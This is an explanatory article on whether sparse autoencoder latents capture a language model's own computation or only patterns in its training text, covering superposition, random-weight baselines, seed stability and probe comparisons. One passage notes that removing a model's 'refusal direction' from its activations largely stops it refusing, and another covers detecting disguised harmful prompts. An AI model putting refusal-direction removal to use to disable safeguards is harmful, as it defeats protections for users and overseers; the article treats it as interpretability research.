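# Do sparse autoencoder features reflect a model's computation or only its data?

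## What is the difference between a feature of the model and a feature of its data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. They record the numbers a language model produces internally as it processes text, and train the SAE to rebuild those numbers using only a few of its many thousands of components at a time. Many components are active on recognisable kinds of text, such as passages in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have often taken such components to be the concepts the model itself uses.

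That reading may be wrong. An SAE is trained only on recordings of a network processing text, and these recordings contain two kinds of patterns. The network uses some in its computation. Others were already in the text and passed through the network without affecting its output. An SAE could learn either kind.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors, and the last step turns them into predictions of the next token. An activation is the vector the network produces for one token at one layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to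 each coordinate, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons are the coordinates of the vector between the two matrices. The entries of the matrices are weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a very small example, with two features stored in a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. ReLU applied to the number recovers the first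 feature, and ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in ten thousand.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other even when nothing cancels. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) draws five features in a plane as the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the other feature. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

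### What an SAE is trained to do

If activations are built this way, a researcher who wants the features has to find more directions than there are dimensions, without knowing any of them beforehand. An SAE attempts this with two maps. For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

and the decoder computes a reconstruction

x̂ = Dz + c.

The vector z is much longer than x. Each of its entries is a latent, a word that says nothing about whether the network uses it. Each column of D is the direction that the matching latent contributes to the reconstruction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a large stock of recorded activations:

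‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. Training could shrink this penalty without making the latents any sparser, by making every latent tiny and every column of D enormous. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, prevents this in the standard way, by requiring each column to have length 1. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. In either case, researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once.

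This loss depends on the network only through x and has no term for the network's weights or output. If two networks are identical up to some layer but do completely different things after it, SAEs trained at that layer on the same text have the same loss function and the same best dictionary.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of mechanisms, the pieces of computation that a network's weights carry out. Sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, decomposes the activations that enter and leave these mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. Levine worries that an SAE may impose a new coordinate system that only makes the activations easier to describe.

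### Two definitions

In a separate essay the same month, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who had helped write that paper and were both then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished features of the activations from features of the model. They tentatively proposed a precise definition of each.

Features of the activations are the units that reveal the statistical structure of the activations at a layer. One could define them as the decomposition that gives the shortest description of the activations in bits. Features of the model are the units in which the network's computation is structured. We can define them using a graph of the whole network, with one node per feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps compute a later one. The features of the model are the decomposition that makes this graph as simple as possible, with few edges and separate modules for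 circuits that do separate jobs.

In principle, recorded activations are enough to work out the shortest description, but the simplest graph also depends on the weights. Nobody has a procedure for finding that graph in a large network, so the definition describes what to look for but doesn't provide a test.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale that separates the two definitions. A researcher can show that some decoder reads a feature's value from an activation, or even recover the exact direction that carries it, without knowing whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the supposed route. The top level also requires an account in terms of features that correctly predicts cases it wasn't fitted to. Claims about features of the model belong near the top of the scale, above the recovery of directions that SAEs are trained for.

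### Four ways for the two to come apart

Chughtai and Bushnaq argued mostly by example. In one example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them. Every input in the data lies on one complicated curve in the plane, so x and y are tightly related. The trained network doesn't use this relationship and treats x and y as if they were independent. The curve still appears in the activations. For instance, if a layer only rotates the plane, its output contains the same curve, rotated, and an SAE trained on that output will divide the curve into segments and assign latents to them.

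Real text contains far more relationships of this sort than a finite network could learn to use. Activations are transformations of inputs, and many relationships in the inputs remain in the activations whether or not any weight depends on them. A full account of a model's activations might therefore be harder to produce than a full account of the model.

A network may also use a structure that an SAE finds but divide it up differently. Suppose activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can cover the curve with 500 short segments, with only a few latents active at any point. Suppose also that the network's later layers use 100 directions, which are coarser than the SAE's over most of the curve and much finer over a few stretches that matter for the output. Some latents will resemble some of these directions, but most will not, and the activations don't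 show which stretches matter. Chughtai and Bushnaq gave a real example of latents that tile a curve this way. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, an SAE trained on the input to the first layer finds latents for segments of the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text.

Later work suggests that the number of segments is partly an artifact of the loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a toy circle can lower their loss slightly by covering it with more latents, possibly leaving fewer for rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a regime called shattering, in which different parts of one curved feature activate almost entirely separate groups of latents. Extra latents can also lower the loss when the data has no curve. Shi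 and colleagues recount a test by Makelov and co-workers on two round clusters in a hundred dimensions, where the right answer is two features. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

Suppose a layer represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape independently, so the model's features are the two colours and the two shapes. An SAE with four latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly in two ways. It can have a latent for each colour and each shape, with two active on every input, or a latent for each combination, with only one active. Reconstruction error is zero either way, so the loss differs only in the sparsity term. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the separate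 latents sum to 2 on every input, while the single combined latent has the value √2, about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower for the combined latents, even though later layers use colour and shape separately.

Chughtai and Bushnaq told a reader who had misunderstood them that an SAE does not always learn combinations. Suppose k of nine possible colours and k of nine possible shapes are active on an input. Separate latents for colours and shapes give an L0 of 2k. If one combined latent fires for each active pair, the L0 is k².

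| Active in each factor (k) | L0, separate latents (2k) | L0, combined latents (k²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

At k = 3 the 18 separate latents are sparser than the 81 combined ones, so a well-tuned SAE should find colours and shapes. This conclusion depends on the assumption about pairs, because three combined latents, each joining a different colour to a different shape, could in principle add up to the same activation as six separate ones. But the assumption seems fair, since a standard encoder computes each latent without reference to the others and has no obvious way to pick out such a set of pairs.

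The network's weights are the same in every row of the table, but the inputs differ, and the sparsest dictionary changes with them. The dictionaries that real SAEs learn also depend on the text used to train the SAEs. Even an SAE that found separate colours and shapes would not show which features the network uses, because those need not be the ones with the lowest L0. The network's later layers might read the 81 combinations instead, if those suited what they compute next.

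Dorrell derives a related effect from the loss. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active, so a latent for digits in base64 cannot coexist with a latent for base64 in general. This explains why a general latent in a small SAE splits into several specific ones in a larger SAE, which had puzzled researchers. On Dorrell's analysis, the splitting results from the SAE method and is not evidence that networks fail to encode hierarchies.

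Chughtai and Bushnaq's remaining example concerns the by-products of a calculation. An MLP layer with ten neurons must compute x² from a number x. Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, which gives a line that is flat up to some threshold and sloped beyond it (or the reverse). A weighted sum of the ten outputs can closely approximate x². The ten weights define one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values, and the rest of the network uses only the activations' component along that direction. The activations also vary along the nine other directions at right angles to it, because every neuron responds to x. The SAE's error term gives variation in every direction equal weight, and nothing in the recorded activations identifies the direction that carries x².

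In a network this small, we can find the direction by reading the output weights or by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neuron values. Both methods use the computation that comes after the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq then scaled the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results into a 10,000-dimensional vector. Each neuron now serves twenty functions on average, so looking at the output weights is no longer enough to separate them. An SAE trained on the neurons would still return latents, and these could look convincing, because the texts that activate a given latent would tend to involve the same function. The problem would appear only when someone tried to trace how the latents affect the next layer and found a complicated mix of interactions.

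Bushnaq has since described a case in which no single dictionary would capture the model's computation well. A model has directions for a thousand animals, all lying within a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others read size, which also applies to houses and economies. Either a sum of animals or a sum of attributes gives the activation, but adding the two counts everything twice. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections in a graph built from animals, while a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has fifty in a graph built from attributes. Some readers replied that an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes. Bushnaq answered that particular circuits still depend on the elephant direction, and that a graph without it does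 not show this dependence.

### Does the wrong breakdown matter?

Several readers of the original essay accepted the examples but doubted the conclusion. They said that in the colour and shape case, the SAE has found the right concepts and only divided them differently. To find out what red does in the model, a researcher can add the effects of the red-square latent to those of the red-circle latent. They also argued that knowing every concept a model represents would be very informative, even without knowing how the model arranges them, and that researchers could deal with patterns the model ignores by discarding latents that have no effect on its output.

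Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would cover raw neurons. Neurons describe an activation with no reconstruction error, unlike any SAE, and every feature of the model is some linear combination of them. So the neurons also contain the right features, broken down differently, and a researcher could in principle find the proper units by studying what later layers do with the neurons. But finding the proper units is what a decomposition is supposed to do. If that requires studying the rest of the network, then the activations of one layer are not enough, as they had claimed.

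Critics replied that people can at least read SAE latents, while they can learn almost nothing from a list of neuron values. This is a good point, but it shifts the argument from what the model computes with to what people find useful. SAE latents and neurons may also differ less than both sides assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing circuits. A sparse basis isn't necessarily readable, but if neurons are equally sparse, sparsity alone is a poor reason to prefer the SAE.

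When challenged, Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their argument was not conclusive. Their examples show that an SAE trained on one layer cannot determine which of several decompositions the network uses. They do not show how often the SAE's decomposition differs from the network's in real models, or how serious the difference is, and a researcher could reasonably hold that single-layer decompositions are a large step in the right direction and need only correction. Chughtai and Bushnaq wanted decomposition methods to use information about the network's computation from the start, as end-to-end SAEs and transcoders do, but they doubted that any such method in its current form would handle all four examples.

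The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, criticised the then widespread assumption that SAE latents are the model's real variables. The essayist later judged that far fewer people still held that view, and that SAEs remained useful mainly for exploration.

### Why the two kinds of feature overlap

SAEs very likely find at least some features that the model uses. When a regularity in text helps with prediction, such as the language a passage is written in, training tends to produce weights that detect and use it, and the regularity then appears as a pattern in the activations. Training also tunes earlier layers to produce activations that later layers can use. The doubtful cases are regularities that appear in the activations even though they were too rare, too complex or too unhelpful for prediction for the model to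 have learned them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most developed case that SAEs find something real. They suppose that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, the efficient dictionary is unique, and any smaller dictionary that still describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. In their example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until a tree appears on its own, when the speaker has to use "sidewalktree" and a second word that subtracts the sidewalk.

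Peng and colleagues' proof requires every combination of features, up to the maximum number active at once, to occur somewhere in the inputs. The world of coloured squares and circles doesn't meet this requirement, because no object has a colour without a shape or two colours at once, so the sidewalktree argument does not apply to it. Real text is more varied. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. They also found general latents that faded as the dictionary grew and came back in still larger ones. This finding fits poorly with Dorrell's result, though the two theories measure sparsity differently. Dorrell uses the sum of the latents' values, while Peng and colleagues cap how many can be active.

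So much stability across sizes makes it unlikely that latents are arbitrary. But this is evidence about the activations, because the theory starts from an equation for the activation vector that includes no later layer. An atom in this sense could be a regularity that the network carries along but never uses, or one that its output depends on.

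## Can the usual tests tell learned computation from structure in the data?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily someone can describe its latents. Some also test whether single latents detect known concepts and whether changing latents alters the model's output predictably. An SAE that only describes the text might do well on all of these tests. To find out, researchers have repeated them on untrained networks and with SAEs whose training is severely restricted.

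### How a language model scores latents

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. They give it the passages on which a latent is most active, and it writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages contain tokens that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and it predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. The auto-interpretability score measures how often these predictions are right.

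EleutherAI researchers note in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that a low score can mean either that the latent is hard to interpret or only that the description is poor. The score also doesn't measure what the network does with the activation afterwards, so a latent that doesn't affect the output can score as well as one that does.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

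In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active at once.

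They did this for the trained model and for three versions with random weights. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the table that assigns each token its starting vector. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

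Meta's Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where latents from random networks scored relatively low. It also seems easy for an SAE to score well. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse but were about as interpretable.

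One common metric involves the rest of the network by measuring how much worse the model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. This comparison makes no sense for a random network, which predicts badly either way.

The first version of the paper, posted in January 2025, was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title makes a claim about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues do not argue that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

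### Why random networks give readable latents

Suppose that an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiply it by any matrix W:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W leaves the sparse vector z unchanged and changes the dictionary from D to WD. If an SAE can find D from x, an SAE trained on Wx can in principle find WD, and its latents will be active on the same inputs. Adding a little noise to x changes nothing important, because W only reshapes the noise. W can be random, as long as it doesn't map different directions to the same one.

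Token embeddings are an extreme case. Let z have one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and let D be the embedding table. Then the token's embedding is x = Dz, and z has a single active entry even if the table is random. In the noise control, a token has no fixed vector, so there is no such table for the SAE to find.

Real layers also include nonlinearities, so this algebra explains only part of the result. Heap and colleagues passed toy data, with three sparse features in two dimensions, through a random two-layer network with a ReLU, and the output still looked like sparse features in superposition. In another toy test, random networks produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise. So a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input, or add some of its own. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters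 more in transformers.

One measure did separate trained from random models. It is the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, computed on the passages that activate the latent most. Entropy is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of trained models but was generally lower in random models, where latents stayed tied to single tokens. One latent from layer 20 of a random model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, though the language model described it as nouns for entities with authority over something. Only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with a high score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could capture.

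Researchers gave much the same explanation in an early 2025 forum thread about whether the result was a "dead salmon" moment for SAEs, a reference to a study that cast doubt on much brain-imaging research. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, so the average score can be high even if no latents are abstract. One commenter expected latents from random networks to look much worse than real ones on inspection.

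In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights and found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished the random model from the trained one. The random model gave many single-token latents, and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, which the researchers could not make sense of. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because meaningful concepts are already sparse in text, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a game. If so, readable latents are better evidence of learned computation in chess models than in language models.

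### Restricting what the SAE can learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. The SAE's input activations still contain everything the network learned. If a restricted SAE scores well, that shows the test doesn't require well-learned latents, but it doesn't show that the latents come from the text alone.

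They began with artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that missing them barely increases it.

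TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on every input, was the exception. It recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. With equal frequencies, the other three recovered almost none and explained about 67% of the variance.

This is a hard test. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add interference of roughly 0.45 to the reading of any one feature. Even an encoder that used the true directions would get readings from dozens of inactive features as strong as that of a typical active one. But TopK's success when all features were equally frequent shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The activations were constructed to satisfy the superposition hypothesis, and no model produced them, yet most of the SAEs still missed most of the features.

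Korznikov and colleagues trained three partly random SAEs on real activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The first had a decoder frozen at random directions. The second, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a frozen random encoder and learned only its decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

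They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on reconstruction, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, a researcher picks the single latent that best separates texts with some concept from texts without it, and trains a linear classifier on that latent. Causal editing starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages the edit's success at changing the target attribute and its success at leaving the others unchanged.

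The random baselines score close to trained SAEs in the headline comparisons, which combine results from different baselines: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

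The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. The editing test is also not very informative in some of these settings. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of no credit for the target attribute and full credit for the others. On Llama, one baseline had zero explained variance and still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

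The benchmarks have other problems. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. The other metrics were noisier than researchers had assumed, and worse at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A decoder direction of length 1 with cosine 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

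d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. The SAE is free to choose u. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a random r has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. So u can point almost exactly at the feature, and d then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Without any learning, even the best of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would typically reach less than 0.1.

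Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of reaching an arbitrary feature exactly. The calculation is right, but a latent can influence whatever reads a feature without matching that feature exactly. The encoder is also fully trainable and determines when a latent is active, and auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active.

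Their own results show how much the learned component matters. The SAEs in this table differ only in how far the decoder could move from its random start:

| Minimum cosine to random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
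| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Removing the last 0.31 reduces reconstruction and editing performance far more than any earlier step did. The editing result therefore shows that a modest learned component is enough, not that random directions work as well as learned ones.

The probing result is harder to dismiss because the score hardly changes when the decoder is completely frozen. When the encoder is frozen instead, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, yet the score is still 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Finding a latent that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated that concept.

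### Does changing a latent settle the question?

Intervention looks like a more direct test because it involves the computation after the activation. If changing a latent doesn't affect the output across a wide range of inputs, researchers can discard that latent, as readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay suggested.

An effect on the output is weaker evidence. Suppose later layers read a feature along a direction v, and a latent's direction d has a cosine of 0.6 with v. Adding d to the activation changes the reading along v 60% as much as adding v would. The output then changes in the expected way, even though the model doesn't read along d. The combined latents for coloured shapes have the same problem. Turning off "red square" and turning on "blue square" changes only the colour, even if the model has separate features for colour and shape.

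Causal editing is stricter than this, because it copies latent values from another input. Suppose the edit should turn a square blue by copying from a blue circle. Latents that each combine colour and shape can only produce a blue circle or a mixture of the two objects, never a blue square. But training selects which latents to copy, and the test scores them as a group, so the group can produce the right edit even if no latent in it is a unit of the model.

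*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how an edit can also work through a route that the model never normally uses. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is −1 when a concept is absent and +1 when it is present, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but changing it would change the output. A researcher replaces the component of (−1, 0) along the diagonal (1, 1) with the corresponding component of (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has changed, so the diagonal direction appears to carry the concept, even though the model uses neither coordinate to process the concept on real inputs.

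### Different text and different seeds

SAEs trained on the same model differ greatly depending on their training text. If the latents were the model's own units, these SAEs should agree with each other. Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs with identical settings on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on chatbot conversations. They then looked for the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

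One latent from the conversation-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile-trained one. Removing that latent's direction also stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues then trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this task.

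The experiment used only one SAE for each combination, on one small model, so chance may have affected the result. The Pile-trained SAE missed a direction that the model's behaviour depends on, probably because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile and using one of about 32,000 latents for them would do little to lower its training loss. A researcher therefore can't take a concept's absence from a dictionary as evidence that the model lacks it, though the latents the SAE did find may still be correct.

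SAEs that differ only in their random seed also learn partly different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but from different random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others.

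Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87, but its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

Latents match across seeds more often in SAEs with the older ReLU design and sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs, and more often in small dictionaries than in large ones. In a text embedding model, Peng and colleagues found matches for 92% of latents in dictionaries of 512, but only 55% in dictionaries of 32,768.

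Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction increased the model's prediction error much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often.

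Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which auto-interpretability scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although those that remained could still get high interpretability scores. A stable latent is therefore much more likely to reflect something that training put into the activations. But the matching compares only decoder directions, so stability doesn't show that later layers use the latent.

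The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they span nearly the same subspace in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it up differently with each seed.

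## What does it show that linear probes beat SAEs?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Some researchers have instead tested SAEs on practical tasks, reasoning that latents should make these tasks easier if they match the model's own concepts. In the most influential of these tests, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to detect harmful requests. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler, and in March 2025 the team said it would make SAE research a lower priority.

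### Why a few latents should generalise better

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. It gives each activation x a score, w · x + b, and training adjusts w and b so that examples of a concept score higher than other examples. A dense probe can weight every dimension of x, which means several thousand weights in a model of moderate size. A sparse SAE probe, as in the sparse-probing benchmark, uses only one or a few latents.

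A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can use anything that separates the two groups of training examples, including accidents of data collection. If the harmful prompts happen to be shorter, the probe may partly learn to detect length. A classifier whose only input is a latent for harmful requests can't learn to detect length. So if latents approximate the concepts a model uses, a sparse probe might do slightly worse than a dense one on data like its training set but should do better on new kinds of data, where the accidents are different.

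### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this prediction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections. Both sets included prompts altered to disguise a harmful request or to place harmful-looking text inside an innocent task. The test set used alterations that didn't occur in training.

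The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1. The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones.

Probes on single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set well. Smith and colleagues also tried sets of 2 to 50 latents. With about 20, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. It is less clear how much worse they did, because Smith and colleagues call the difference distinct in their summary but describe it in their detailed results as generally small once a probe has at least five latents.

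The SAEs' training text was a plausible reason for their weaker performance, since the features an SAE learns depend heavily on it. The original SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations on general text rather than on conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped by similar amounts, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

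Smith and colleagues also tested the SAE without limiting the probe to a few latents. They trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with dense probes on the original activations. The reconstructions lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new prompts (0.039 after fine-tuning). These probes could use every dimension, so the drop must come from the SAE. Some of the information that helps a probe handle new prompts is in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

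### The same contest on 113 tasks

That study tested only one concept in one model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

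Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes are a useful addition to five standard classification methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. Choosing on validation data prevents a lucky test score from making SAE probes look useful. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

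The researchers had expected SAEs to do better when a dense probe is hard to train. To test this, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

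An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat dense probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could also combine information from several tokens.

On eight tasks where the type of data changed between training and testing, ordinary logistic regression often generalised better than SAE probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it was inactive on the French phrase. The model might still use this latent, perhaps to predict the next English word. The latent might also reflect the SAE's training text. The person running the test wanted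 a latent that detects living rooms across languages, and the test shows that this one doesn't.

### Could a perfect SAE lose?

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the model might have suitable concepts that the SAE learned poorly or missed. The SAE's dictionary might also represent accidental patterns in the dataset as well as it represents the real signal, so sparsity would not make a probe more likely to rely on the signal. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

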